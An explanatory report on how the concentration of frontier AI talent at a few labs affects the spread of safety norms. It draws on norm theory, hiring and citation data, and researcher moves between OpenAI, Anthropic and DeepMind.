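# How the concentration of frontier AI talent affects the spread of safety norms

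## What is a safety norm, and why would the concentration of researchers matter?

A safety norm is a safety practice that people in a field follow partly because they see others follow it and expect disapproval if they don't. Possible examples in artificial intelligence include testing a new model for dangerous abilities, letting outsiders check the tests, and holding a model back when the results are bad. The conduct of frontier labs matters most. These companies train models at or near the highest current level of capability, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) sets the cutoff at a year behind the best existing systems. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are the best-known frontier labs.

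A few such companies employ most of the people who can build the most capable systems. Talent concentration is the degree to which these people work at only a few companies. The researchers know and cite one another and change jobs among the same firms. Whether this concentration helps safety norms spread or makes them stall is an open question, and the answer depends a good deal on how one defines "norm" and "spread".

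### What makes a practice a norm

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) sets out the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri's account, which ties a norm to two beliefs. A person believes that enough others in the group conform, and that enough of them expect her to conform and may punish her if she doesn't. How many is "enough" differs from person to person. Her wish to conform depends on these beliefs, so she may stop if she loses them. Plenty of shared behaviour is habit rather than a norm. The encyclopedia gives the example of brushing one's teeth in the morning, which people would go on doing if their neighbours stopped.

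Two AI companies can therefore do the same thing while only one of them follows a safety norm. Anthropic and the Chinese company Z.ai have both run models on CyberGym, a public benchmark of whether a model can find vulnerabilities in real software, so a tally of companies that ran the test would count both. The *AI Safety Index* (2026), for which the nonprofit Future of Life Institute asked seven experts to grade nine AI companies, lists Anthropic's run as part of a cyber risk evaluation but notes that Z.ai's score of 43.2% had nothing to do with risk assessment.

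A company policy is a rule that management sets for its own staff and can change. Safety frameworks are policies in this sense. In them, labs publish which capabilities they treat as dangerous and which safeguards they will apply when a model has those capabilities. A framework is evidence of a norm only if a lab adopts it because its peers have one, or because it expects criticism for having none.

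Legislatures make laws, and courts and regulators enforce them. O'Donnell (2007), in *Social Norms & Law*, describes norms as informal, often unspoken rules whose penalties come from the community. Unlike a statute, a norm also can't be amended on a chosen date. Still, laws and norms often cover the same conduct, such as which side of the road to drive on (Kelly, Westra and Setman, 2025).

A lab that tests a model for dangerous capabilities in 2026 may be following its own policy, obeying a statute or doing what its peers expect, and the published report could look much the same in each case. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, some in force and some still to take effect, require large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments when they deploy a new frontier model. If a lab explains at length why it skipped a test, that is a useful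 clue that somebody expected one.

Scholars disagree about whether a norm needs punishment. *The Evolution of Norms* counts a rule as a norm only if sanctions back it, and reserves the term "social norm" for rules that both victims and bystanders enforce. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that some norms carry no sanctions, and that people often conform even when nobody could catch them. The stricter view seems safer to use for AI labs, since they have strong commercial reasons to skip a slow test. The encyclopedia also reports an experiment by Reuben and Riedl (2013) that suggests punishment matters when groups of players can contribute to a common good. Without punishment, every group drifted towards contributing nothing, but with punishment, a substantial share of groups kept to the highest contributions.

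### Four stages

A practice can go part of the way to becoming a norm and stop there. The political scientists Finnemore and Sikkink (1998), in *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change*, divide the life of an international norm into emergence, a cascade of adoption, and internalisation, when people take it for granted. Their stages describe a whole community. To follow a practice from one researcher or lab to the next, a different division is handier:

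1. People hear of the practice.
2. They endorse it.
3. They, or their employers, carry it out.
4. They penalise those who do not.

One example of a safety norm is testing a model for dangerous capabilities before release. Staff and outside experts try to get the model to help with tasks such as making a biological weapon, and the lab uses the results to decide on safeguards. For Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic had nine biology experts and two chemistry experts probe the model, and also tested whether it could help a user evade DNA order screening.

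Almost everyone at a frontier lab must have heard of such tests, since the leading companies publish long reports on them. Endorsing them takes little effort. DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral had no published safety framework when the Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence in June 2026. Its reviewers gave some credit for signing general safety commitments, though one reviewer dismissed these commitments as "generic and used only as a reference".

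Fewer companies carry out the practice. Five of the nine (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI) described tests for biological and chemical risks in their flagship models. A year earlier, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) had credited three of seven firms with substantive testing for dangerous capabilities. Some of the increase probably reflects the norm spreading, as Meta did add evaluations, but the two counts cover different sets of companies and apply different standards. xAI relied heavily on question sets about biology, chemistry and laboratory protocols, and a reviewer found "gaping holes" in its risk assessment, so a 2026 count of firms with substantive testing might well be four.

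The evidence is weakest for penalties. The panel gave an F for risk assessment to each of the four companies that described no biological or chemical tests. This third-party disapproval fits the definition in *The Evolution of Norms*, but it is mild. A company doesn't lose anything it needs by getting a bad grade, and three of the four, all except Z.ai, did not even answer the institute's survey. A researcher who turned down a job because a lab had skipped its tests would be better evidence that a norm exists among researchers.

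The stages of a norm's spread also involve different people. Researchers hear of a practice and endorse it, but executives decide when a model ships. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported that more than two dozen sources saw the gap between AI's power and human control over it widening dangerously fast. The New Voice of Ukraine's retelling of the same story, *OpenAI and Anthropic researchers warn new AI models may be too powerful* (2026), says staff also accuse management of putting the technology race above safety. Two dozen sources cannot establish how common the worry is inside two large companies. But if it is common, a norm could have nearly full support among the people who build the models and still fail to govern what their employers do.

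### Why concentration could help, and why it could hurt

Suppose that a few hundred people do most frontier research and that most of them have a friend at each rival lab. News of a new test would spread within weeks. Someone who cut corners would keep meeting the same people as reviewers, colleagues, and eventually bosses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that sanctions generally work well in groups like this, where members are few, deal with one another repeatedly, and can all see who did what.

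A practice also needs fewer adopters to spread through a small field. If a lab will adopt a practice once most of its peers have, then in a field of five labs, three adopters may be enough for the other two to follow. A small field helps especially with complex contagion, in which a person adopts a practice only after several contacts have.

The same facts also support the opposite expectation, most clearly when labs compete. Suppose two labs each choose whether to run a slow safety test before release. Without a norm, each does better by skipping the test whatever the other does, so both skip it, though both would prefer that both test. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Bicchieri argues that a norm changes the payoffs, because once labs expect testing of one another, a lab no longer gains by skipping while its rival tests. Both labs testing then becomes a stable outcome. But testing alone is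 still the worst result for a lab, so both labs skipping remains stable too. Which outcome they reach depends on what each expects of the other.

A small group of labs can adopt or abandon a practice quickly, because each lab is a large share of the others' peers. In a group of four, when one lab retreats, each remaining lab sees a third of its peers change their behaviour. Something like this seems to have happened to promises to pause. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or voided earlier pledges to stop unilaterally if their models approached danger thresholds, in some cases by making a pause depend on what competitors do.

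Secrecy weakens the argument from reputation, because people can only disapprove of what they can see. Bicchieri and Chavez (2010) tested this with a bargaining game over ten dollars. The proposer could choose an even split, a split of $8 to $2, or a coin toss between the two. Most players believed others would accept both the even split and the coin toss as fair. Proposers chose the coin toss most often when responders would know they had chosen it. When responders could see only the resulting amounts, proposers most often chose the $8 to $2 split, which responders could not tell apart from an unlucky toss.

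A ten-dollar game is very different from a model launch, but what labs do can also be hard to see from outside. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, observe that outside evaluators often get limited access to a model, limited information and little time. Outsiders may therefore struggle to tell a weak test from a strong one.

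Secrecy can hide agreement as well as misconduct. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a study in which every landlord interviewed was willing to rent to an unmarried couple, but they guessed that only half of other landlords were. Researchers who aren't allowed to discuss unreleased models with friends at other labs could similarly underestimate one another's support for a safety practice.

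People with similar training may also overlook the same things. None of the nine companies in the 2026 index tested its flagship model in human uplift trials, which are controlled experiments on how much an AI system increases people's ability to cause harm. Almost none secured a truly independent review of its safety evaluations. However, companies in China and France have the same gaps, and cost or fear of disclosure would explain them about as well as oversights shared by a close-knit community.

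Punishing a rule-breaker may benefit the whole group, but the drawbacks fall on the person who does it. In a field with only a handful of large employers, a public critic may lose the chance to work at one of them. Critics also face legal risk. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers faulted Meta for actively enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, and only Anthropic and OpenAI, of the nine companies reviewed, had published a whistleblowing policy.

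Even when members of a small group punish one another freely, they may be enforcing a bad norm. Abbink and colleagues (2017) used public-goods experiments to show that peer punishment can sustain an inefficient norm. If the working norm among frontier researchers were to ship quickly and keep quiet, closer ties would strengthen it. The effect of concentration therefore depends largely on what researchers at one lab can see of another lab, and on the consequences they face for objecting.

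### Measuring concentration and ties

Concentration can refer to people, influence or concern about safety. A figure for one can't be used to measure the others, because one lab might employ half of all frontier researchers while another publishes the most cited papers and a university has most of the people who work on safety.

The Gini coefficient is the usual measure of how unequally something is divided. It runs from 0 (all equal) towards 1 (one holder has everything). For hiring, it is the sum of the gaps between every pair of labs' hires, divided by the number of labs times the total number of hires. If five labs make 50, 30, 10, 5 and 5 of 100 hires, the largest lab's gaps with the other four are 20, 40, 45 and 45. The lab with 30 hires has gaps of 20, 25 and 25 with the three smaller ones, and the remaining pairs have gaps of 5, 5 and 0. The ten gaps add up to 230, and dividing by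 5 × 100 = 500 gives a Gini of 0.46. If one lab had made all the hires, the gaps would have added up to 400 and the Gini would have been 0.8, the highest possible value for five labs.

The Gini coefficient depends heavily on which companies are counted. Adding five start-ups that hired nobody raises it from 0.46 to 0.73, even though no hires have changed. It also doesn't distinguish between labs, so it would stay the same if the most careful lab and the most careless one swapped hiring totals.

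Researchers study ties by mapping them as networks. In a coauthorship network, each point is a researcher, and a line joins two who have written a paper together. In a mobility network, the points are organisations, and arrows show how many people moved from one to another. A broker is a person who lies on many of the shortest paths between two groups. Suppose six researchers at one lab and four at another have never written together, but all ten have written with the same professor, and nobody else links them. The shortest path for each of the 24 cross-lab pairs then runs through the professor. She could carry a testing method from one lab to the other, and if she left the field, the labs would lose that connection.

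Homophily is the tendency of people to form ties with others like themselves. A simple measure is the share of a group's ties that stay inside the group. If safety researchers have 50 coauthorship ties and 40 of them are with other safety researchers, the share is 0.8. Whether that is high depends on how much of the field the group makes up. In a field of 100 people with ten safety researchers, a safety researcher who picked coauthors at random would pick another safety researcher about 9% of the time, so 0.8 would indicate strong separation. In a field made up mostly of safety researchers, it would indicate very little.

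Most of the data for such maps comes from citations, coauthorship and job moves, and penalties for breaking a norm seldom show up in any of them. Citations can show that authors knew of a piece of work, but not whether they agreed with it or whether their employers act on it. Coauthorship shows who has worked together closely enough to pass on a method, but it misses everything labs don't publish and can't show whether either author would object if the other dropped a safety practice. Job moves show who could have taken a practice from one lab to another, but not whether the new employer let them use it.

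## How concentrated is frontier AI research?

Companies built over 90% of the notable AI models of 2025 but wrote only about a ninth of the AI papers published in 2024. How concentrated frontier research looks therefore depends on whether one counts models or papers. The choice matters for safety norms because the people who decide whether to test a model may not be the ones who write the most widely read papers.

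### Models and papers

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey of the field, lists 95 notable models from 2025. Companies built 87 of them, universities built one, and the other seven came from collaborations between the two or from elsewhere. The research group Epoch AI picks the models by hand, based on criteria such as state-of-the-art results, historical importance or heavy citation, so the list does not include every model.

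OpenAI released 19 of the models, Google 12, Alibaba 11, Anthropic 7 and xAI 5, together more than half the list. The Gini coefficient across the 20 organisations in the index's chart is about 0.47. That is lower than one might expect from talk of a closed frontier, but the calculation counts minor and flagship releases equally and excludes organisations that released nothing.

Academia wrote 68.1% of the roughly 258,000 AI publications of 2024, government institutions 12.4% and industry 11.5%, leaving aside papers whose authors had no known affiliation. Industry's share was higher in the United States, at about a quarter. Companies seem to be losing ground among the most-cited AI papers, with 19 of the top 100 for 2022 but only six for 2024.

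The 2024 count of six apparently covers only papers whose authors all work in industry, since Google alone appears on seven of the 2024 papers and Microsoft on five. Some of the drop from 19 to six may therefore come from companies writing more with universities. The 2024 list could also still change as citations accumulate.

Cost explains much of the gap between the two counts. Konwinski estimates in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* that training a new version of a frontier model costs billions of dollars, which universities can't afford. But a small team can write a paper on a modest budget. Submissions to NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, rose from 3,240 in 2017 to 21,575 in 2025, according to *Self-rankings as a predictor of scientific impact beyond peer review*, and frontier labs can hardly account for most of them.

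Companies also have a commercial reason to release a model but keep the research behind it private, because customers pay for the model while competitors can read a published paper for free. According to Stanford HAI, developers released 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 without their training code.

Most people who write about AI never have to decide whether a frontier model is safe to release, so academic support for a safety practice is weak evidence that the practice has spread to the people who do.

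### Where the researchers work

Counting people gives a result somewhere in between. *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026) followed 42,000 AI researchers in the United States between 2001 and 2021. The study used names, employers and locations to match authors in a large publication database to the US Census Bureau's confidential job records. It counted anyone who had published mostly on AI or a neighbouring topic as an AI researcher.

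In 2001, 48% of these researchers worked in industry; by 2019, 68% did. Industry's share of AI papers grew much less over roughly the same period, from 27% to 32%. If we credit every paper to either industry or academia, these figures imply that the average academic wrote about two and a half times as many papers as the average industry researcher at the start of this period, and about four and a half times as many by the end. Estimates based on paper counts therefore understate industry's share of researchers, by a growing margin.

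One reason is that researchers publish less after they leave academia. Akcigit and colleagues compared academics who moved to industry for good with academics of the same age and field who changed jobs within academia in the same year. Three years after the move, the researchers in industry wrote 65% fewer papers a year than the comparison group and were 30 percentage points less likely to publish anything. They also obtained over six times as many patents. The two groups had followed similar trends before the move, which makes it more plausible that the new job caused the drop. But researchers who had already lost interest in publishing might be more inclined to choose industry.

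Pay has also become far more unequal. The top 1% of AI researchers in industry earned about $595,000 in 2001 and $1.94 million in 2021, both in 2015 dollars. Pay for their academic counterparts rose from $301,000 to $392,000. The real gap is probably larger, since the industry figure leaves out unexercised stock options and capital gains. Employers evidently regard a few researchers as very hard to replace.

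None of this shows how many researchers work at frontier labs. "Industry" in the study means any employer other than a university, college or business school, so it includes hospitals and banks. The data also stop in 2021, the year Anthropic was founded and the year before ChatGPT came out.

The study's evidence on large firms has a similar problem. After 2017, the share of young academics who left each year for an "incumbent" (a firm at least 20 years old with at least 1,000 employees) rose from 2.6% to 3.8%, while moves to other firms stayed flat. OpenAI and Anthropic are too young to count as incumbents. Google turned 20 in 2018, so part of the rise may have come from Google starting to count as an incumbent rather than from a change in where academics went.

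### How many people do frontier work?

There doesn't seem to be a published count of frontier researchers. The usual substitute is company headcount, but even those figures are imprecise. *AI Talent Benefits & Compensation Guide 2026* (2026), a recruiter's guide that cites CNBC, puts OpenAI at 4,500 staff, on the way to 8,000 by the end of 2026, and Anthropic at between 3,000 and 5,000 in May 2026. Google DeepMind still had many more staff than either company in September 2025, according to Epoch AI (2025).

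These numbers are hard to compare. Epoch AI's *AI companies* database treats DeepMind as a division and OpenAI as a whole company, so the OpenAI count includes support staff, while the DeepMind count may omit Google employees who do the same work. Market research firms often report higher headcounts than the press does, and *Trends in economic inputs to AI* could not explain the difference because the firms do not publish their methods.

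Many of these employees don't do frontier research. According to the recruiter's guide, OpenAI's new hires are going mostly into product, engineering, research and sales. Epoch AI points out that job postings can't establish what share of staff work in each role, because they show whom a company wants to hire rather than whom it employs, and a single listing may lead to ten hires or none.

If between a quarter and a half of the 7,500 to 9,500 people at OpenAI and Anthropic work on frontier research, the two labs have about 1,900 to 4,750 frontier researchers. That share is a guess, and the total leaves out DeepMind, xAI, Meta and every Chinese lab. The total is equal to about 1% to 2% of the 220,520 people in the United States whom the data firm Zeki classes as AI authors and inventors.

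Counting only the staff of frontier labs as frontier researchers is also circular, because those labs then employ all the talent by definition, however many capable people work in universities. Talent concentration concerns everyone who is *able* to do frontier work, but this ability is hard to judge in someone who lacks the computing power to try. A better test might be how quickly outsiders become productive once a lab hires them. If it takes a few weeks, many more people are capable of frontier work than the labs employ.

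### Whose papers get cited

A company can employ few researchers and still shape what the rest of the field reads. In *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, Gnewuch and Ruas (2025) analysed 49,811 papers from ten leading AI conferences, with data up to 2022. They classed a paper as industry-funded if its acknowledgements named a company as a funder. A paper by a company's own staff may not name a funder and would then count as unfunded, so the study measures the influence of company funding better than that of company researchers. The sample also omits NeurIPS, which the database did not cover.

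Industry-funded papers attracted more citations, with a median of 86, against 44 for papers with public or nonprofit funding and 10 for papers with no declared funding. The study's main comparison is the share of papers with high citation impact, which was 12% for industry-funded papers, 4% for those with public or nonprofit funding, and 2% for those with no declared funding.

Those percentages match each group's h-index divided by its number of papers, which makes the comparison misleading. An h-index of 570 means that 570 papers have at least 570 citations each, and 570 is about 12% of the 4,801 industry-funded papers. The h-index for papers with public or nonprofit funding was 893, so a paper in that group needed at least 893 citations to count, while an industry-funded paper needed only 570. The medians are a fairer comparison and suggest that industry-funded papers have an advantage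 of about two to one over other funded work.

The evidence of insularity is weaker than the phrase "greater insularity" in the paper's full title suggests. Industry-funded papers cited other industry-funded papers about 2 percentage points more than the average across funding groups. The other two groups showed a stronger preference for citing papers from their own group. Citation patterns up to 2022 therefore give little reason to think that company-funded researchers had stopped reading other researchers' work, which is mildly encouraging for the spread of safety ideas from universities to the labs.

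Attention in computer science has also become more concentrated. *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion* (Lu, Bao and colleagues, 2026) analyzes 7.2 million papers in the field. The Gini coefficient of citations rose from 0.60 to a peak of 0.69 after 2017, when Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models. It has since fallen slightly. The Gini coefficient of keywords in the papers' abstracts also rose, from 0.26 to 0.33.

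These coefficients measure inequality between papers and between topics, so they can't show that frontier labs have the most influence. They do suggest that a safety practice would get far more attention in one of the few very highly cited papers than in an ordinary one.

### What the labs keep back

Citation data covers only what researchers publish, and frontier labs have been publishing less freely. The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025) recounts that seven current and former Google DeepMind scientists told the Financial Times in 2025 that the lab had introduced stricter vetting of papers. According to details reproduced in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025), "strategic" papers on generative AI had to wait six months, and researchers often had to persuade several colleagues that a paper was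 worth publishing. One researcher said, "I cannot imagine us putting out the transformer papers for general use now."

DeepMind produced 12% of the most-cited AI papers of 2022, according to a count reported by Sifted, so its publication rules can distort figures for the whole field. A six-month delay only moves citations to a later date, but a paper that is never published is missing from the data, and an analyst could mistake its absence for a loss of influence. The rules probably can't explain much of the fall in industry's most-cited papers between 2022 and 2024, though, unless they took effect well before the press reported them.

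DeepMind also reportedly held back research that showed Google's own models performing worse and research that exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's (Sherwood News, *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*). This may harm safety norms more than the delay does. A rival's paper about a flawed model is one of the few ways researchers could find out that a lab had been careless. Outside evaluators are another, but Anthropic and OpenAI, worried about trade secrets, have sought significant control over what evaluators may publish (Stan, 2026, *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*).

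Younger companies publish even less. John Ioannidis of Stanford and colleagues searched for papers by 317 AI "unicorns", private companies worth more than $1 billion. They counted only papers on which a company researcher was the first or corresponding author, and over half of the companies had none. According to a Chinese-language news report, 许 (2026), *超半数AI初创企业从未发表研究论文* ("More than half of AI start-ups have never published a research paper"), the top 5% of the companies, about 16 firms, had over 90% of all the citations, and OpenAI alone had nearly 40%. Yet only eight of OpenAI's roughly 4,500 staff had led five or more papers, according to the same report.

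The study therefore found that influence among start-ups was extremely concentrated, but it missed nearly everyone who works at the most influential one. It also left out blog posts and technical reports, which many AI companies now use to present their research. Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, argued that where a company publishes matters less than whether it releases enough code, data or model weights for others to check its results. This seems right for safety work too, since a detailed technical report could spread a testing method even if no citation database recorded it.

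Some results are first announced without a paper. In July 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a longstanding problem in mathematics, in a tweet (Hammersley, 2026, *Frontier models, transparency and trust*). The tweet had over 39 million views within days.

### Is the concentration overstated?

China is the most obvious reason to doubt that only a few American companies are at the frontier. Chinese developers released 30 notable models in 2025, and American developers released 50. *Inside the AI Index* (Lynch, 2026) reports that American and Chinese models have traded the lead in performance rankings several times since early 2025, and that the best American model led by just 2.7% as of March 2026.

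Several of the Chinese companies also publish their models' weights, the numbers that a model learns in training, so that anyone can download and run the models. In October 2026 the best open-weight model on a measure of cyber capabilities was Z.ai's GLM-5.3. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* estimates that it was six to seven months behind the best closed models. On this measure, Z.ai counts as a frontier lab if the cutoff is less than a year behind the best models, but not if it is three months. Much of the disagreement over how many frontier labs exist comes from using different cutoffs.

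However, open weights make AI capability less concentrated than AI talent. A company can download a strong model such as GLM-5.3 without hiring anyone who could have built it. The company can then skip safety tests, and its staff may not know anyone at a frontier lab. So open weights could make it harder for a safety norm to reach everyone who needs to follow it, even if only a few researchers still build frontier models.

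Revenue differences suggest that frontier AI research will stay concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI firms earn about 10% of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. This must limit what most of them can offer a sought-after researcher.

The ranking of the leading companies is less stable. Fortune (2026) reported in August that Google's models were no longer competitive with the best American ones on intelligence and coding benchmarks, and that some open Chinese models did better than Google's. Less than a year earlier, Gemini 3 had outperformed all its rivals. But changes in rank among the same few companies don't make the frontier less concentrated.

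OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together probably had the equivalent of fewer than 4 million of Nvidia's H100 chips at the end of 2025, out of about 16 million in operation worldwide, according to *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)*. Including DeepMind and Meta would raise the frontier labs' share. The remaining chips are weak evidence against the concentration of frontier research, since chips scattered over many owners and uses don't enable any one owner to train a frontier model.

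Researchers outside the big labs often say that talent is becoming concentrated inside them. Heath (2026) reported in *The AI frontier is closing* that this was a central worry at Open Frontier, a meeting in San Francisco in June 2026. The worry could well be justified, but the meeting is poor evidence for it. Andy Konwinski, whose institute convened the meeting, is campaigning for a well-funded open alternative to the labs, and people who agree with him were more likely to attend.

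Start-ups are a better test, since they could draw researchers away from the established labs. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, is leaving to found one, according to The Verge's *Does Google even want to win at AI?*. So far the newcomers seem to have attracted few senior people. FutureSearch, which forecasts such hires, found that AMI Labs, one of the new companies, has very few researchers with senior experience at the big labs. It also expects further hiring to slow because of contracts that keep departing staff from working for six to twelve months.

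Many successful start-ups would reduce the share of researchers employed by the largest labs, but the field might remain more concentrated than that drop suggests. If the founders and early staff come from those labs, they already know their former colleagues and have probably picked up the same ideas about which tests are worth running. The number of employers would then grow much faster than the circle of people who know one another, and a norm that depends on personal reputation would still spread through much the same group.

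## How do researchers move between labs, and what do they take with them?

Researchers who change jobs can carry safety norms from one company to another, because they have seen how their old employer tests its models and can describe it in meetings at the new one. But they may have chosen the new employer because it already shared their views, in which case the move doesn't spread those norms any further.

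### More concentrated hiring, with changing leaders

*Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) maps job moves between listed companies from 2010 to 2022, using a database of about 535 million employment records. It classes a job as AI-related if the job's title or description contains any of 213 terms. Its mobility networks, one each for the United States, Europe and Southeast Asia, record every move from an AI job at one company to any job at another.

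Across the three markets combined, the Gini coefficient of AI hires rose from 0.602 in 2010 to 0.785 in 2022, and the share of hires made by the top tenth of firms rose from 55.8% to 73.0%. Even so, AI hiring remained less concentrated than hiring of all other workers, for whom the coefficient stayed near 0.885 and the top tenth of firms made about 83% of hires.

Past success in hiring also helped firms slightly more in recruiting AI workers than in recruiting others. In the study's US estimates, a firm with ten times as many past AI hires as another could expect about eleven times as many new ones, compared with about nine times for other workers.

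Yet the leading firms changed often. Li and colleagues ranked firms by PageRank, which gives high scores to firms that attract workers from other high-scoring firms, and called the top tenth the core. In an average year, 72.6% of the US AI core stayed in the core, compared with 90.5% in the network of non-AI moves. If all firms within each core were equally likely to drop out each year, about a fifth of the AI core would stay for five years without a break, compared with three-fifths of the non-AI core.

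That probably exaggerates the instability at the top. The US core had roughly 225 firms in 2022, and a firm near the bottom could drop out because of a few hires, while Amazon and Alphabet were presumably safe. "AI worker" is also a broad category here, since JPMorgan Chase, Walmart and General Motors made the US top ten. OpenAI and Anthropic are missing because the study covers only listed companies.

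Still, turnover among the largest employers can weaken a safety norm. Suppose the ten largest employers of AI researchers agree on a safety practice. Because hiring is concentrated, the agreement covers most people who change jobs. But at the US rate of turnover, almost three of these employers would drop out of the top ten within a year, and their replacements would not have made the agreement. The practice would then last only if the newcomers adopted it, perhaps from the people they hire. A norm that researchers hold personally should survive this turnover better than one that exists only as an agreement between managers.

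The best-connected US firm exchanged AI workers with 711 others, but the partners of such hubs exchanged relatively few workers with one another. News of a practice could spread quickly from a hub to hundreds of firms. A firm that waits until several of its contacts have adopted the practice would be slower to adopt it, since many of the hub's partners have few other contacts.

### Moves between the frontier labs

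Zeki's data covers the labs that Li and colleagues had to leave out. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports Zeki's analysis of 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering roles at ten companies, based on public information from August 2026. The growth rates below are annual averages since 2022.

| Lab | Arrivals per departure | Period of that ratio | Annual growth in research and engineering staff |
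|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 22 | 2025 | 152% |
| OpenAI | 5.7 | 2025 | 97% |
| Meta | 3 | 2025 | not given |
| Google DeepMind | about 2 | third quarter of 2026 | 27% |

DeepMind's ratio had been about 12 in the second quarter of 2023. These ratios depend heavily on growth, so they are not a reliable measure of loyalty. A lab of 100 people that loses ten and doubles in size has hired 110, or 11 for each person who left. If the same lab loses ten and stays the same size, it has hired only ten and its ratio is 1 to 1, even though its staff were just as likely to leave.

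Dividing a lab's growth rate by one less than its ratio of hires to departures gives a rough estimate of retention separate from growth. By this estimate, yearly departures were about 7% of starting staff at Anthropic and 21% at OpenAI. The growth rates and ratios cover different periods, so these numbers could be well off, but Anthropic does seem to have kept its staff better than OpenAI and grown faster.

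Of the people who left DeepMind in the 12 months before Zeki's analysis, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* describes frontier AI as a single, tightly connected ecosystem, and these figures fit that description. A practice that DeepMind staff regarded as normal would have had plenty of chances to reach its rivals.

DeepMind probably ended the year with more specialists in language models and multimodal systems than it started with, even though Zeki found a "net loss" in these areas. Zeki's finding reflects the share of specialists in each group, which was 19.2% of leavers but only 15.6% of joiners. Because two people joined for every one who left, DeepMind would have gained about 31 specialists for every 19 it lost.

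Older figures also favoured Anthropic. In 2025, the venture capital firm SignalFire found that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to move the other way, and that the ratio for DeepMind was almost 11 to 1 (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic*). Anthropic had kept 80% of the people it had hired over the previous two years, compared with 78% at DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. DeepMind's later losses are more striking because its retention was good at that time.

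Public profiles miss a lot that matters for norms. Zeki excludes managers and executives, who decide whether a model ships. It includes "members of technical staff", but that title doesn't show whether someone works on safety. Li and colleagues ended their analysis in 2022, partly because coverage of job changes got worse after that, and they left out moves between their three markets. Profiles give an employer and a date but rarely a reason for leaving, so the data can't distinguish someone who left because her lab skipped a test from someone who left for unrelated reasons.

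### From OpenAI to Anthropic

The founding of Anthropic is the best-known case of researchers moving as a group over safety. Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice president of research, left in 2020 with his sister Daniela and several other researchers, and founded Anthropic the following year. Fortune (2025) attributes their departure partly to concern that OpenAI was putting commercial success ahead of safety. The group came from several parts of OpenAI. Tom Brown had led the engineering of GPT-3, Jack Clark had run policy, and Chris Olah had led research on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model.

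Moving together probably made a large difference to whether Anthropic's founders kept their safety norms. A norm depends on what colleagues expect of one another, and a researcher who changes jobs alone leaves those colleagues behind. She may still think a slow test is worth running, but her new colleagues won't expect her to run it. Anthropic's founders kept their expectations of one another and then hired everyone else, so a newcomer who disagreed was in the minority.

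OpenAI lost senior people who cared about safety when they left to found Anthropic. The new company also became a serious competitor, which may have increased the pressure on both companies to release models quickly. It is therefore hard to say whether Anthropic's founding helped safety norms overall, even if one thinks its own norms are good.

More safety researchers later followed the founders. Jan Leike, who had co-led a team at OpenAI working on the control of superhuman AI, moved to Anthropic in 2024 after complaining that OpenAI favoured "shiny products". John Schulman, an OpenAI cofounder who led its alignment work, joined Anthropic that August, according to *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly*. Others came from outside the labs. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) announced that he was leaving a charitable funder to help design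 the character of Claude, Anthropic's model.

Some people have left Anthropic to work on safety elsewhere. In February 2026, OpenAI hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic as its head of preparedness, who assesses catastrophic risks from OpenAI's models (The Decoder, *OpenAI hires Anthropic's Dylan Scandinaro to lead AI safety*). Benton (2026) describes leaving for METR, an independent evaluator, in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*.

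Lilian Weng's career is harder to classify. Weng was OpenAI's safety lead, left to cofound the start-up Thinking Machines Lab, and by mid-2026 was reportedly returning to OpenAI to work on AI systems that help improve their successors. Anyone counting former safety staff would treat the return as a gain for safety at OpenAI, though the reported job is to speed up AI research.

### Carrying a practice or sorting by belief

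Most of the moves to Anthropic could simply be people with similar beliefs gathering in one place. Suppose two labs, A and B, each have 100 staff, 20 of them safety-minded. Ten safety-minded people move from A to B, and ten who aren't move from B to A. Lab A is now 10% safety-minded and lab B is 30%. An observer who looked only at B would think a safety norm was spreading fast, but the two labs still have 40 safety-minded people in total, and nobody has changed their mind.

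Sorting people this way also slightly reduces the chances to persuade anyone. Before the swap, each person who wasn't safety-minded had 20 safety-minded colleagues. Afterwards, the 90 people at A who aren't safety-minded have 10 each and the 70 at B have 30 each, an average of 18.75. Safety-minded people, meanwhile, have more colleagues who already agree with them.

A practice spreads only if people who didn't move change their behaviour. If five of the 70 others at B took up the newcomers' views, B would have 35 safety-minded people. But if five of the ten left at A gave up those views because they felt outnumbered, the total across both labs would be 40 again. Finding out which effect is larger would require surveying the same people at both labs before and after the move.

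The swap's effect on company policy depends on how much staff support a practice needs. If a lab adopts a test once 25% of its staff insist on it, the swap leads B to adopt the test. If 15% is enough, both labs already had the test before the swap, and A drops it afterward.

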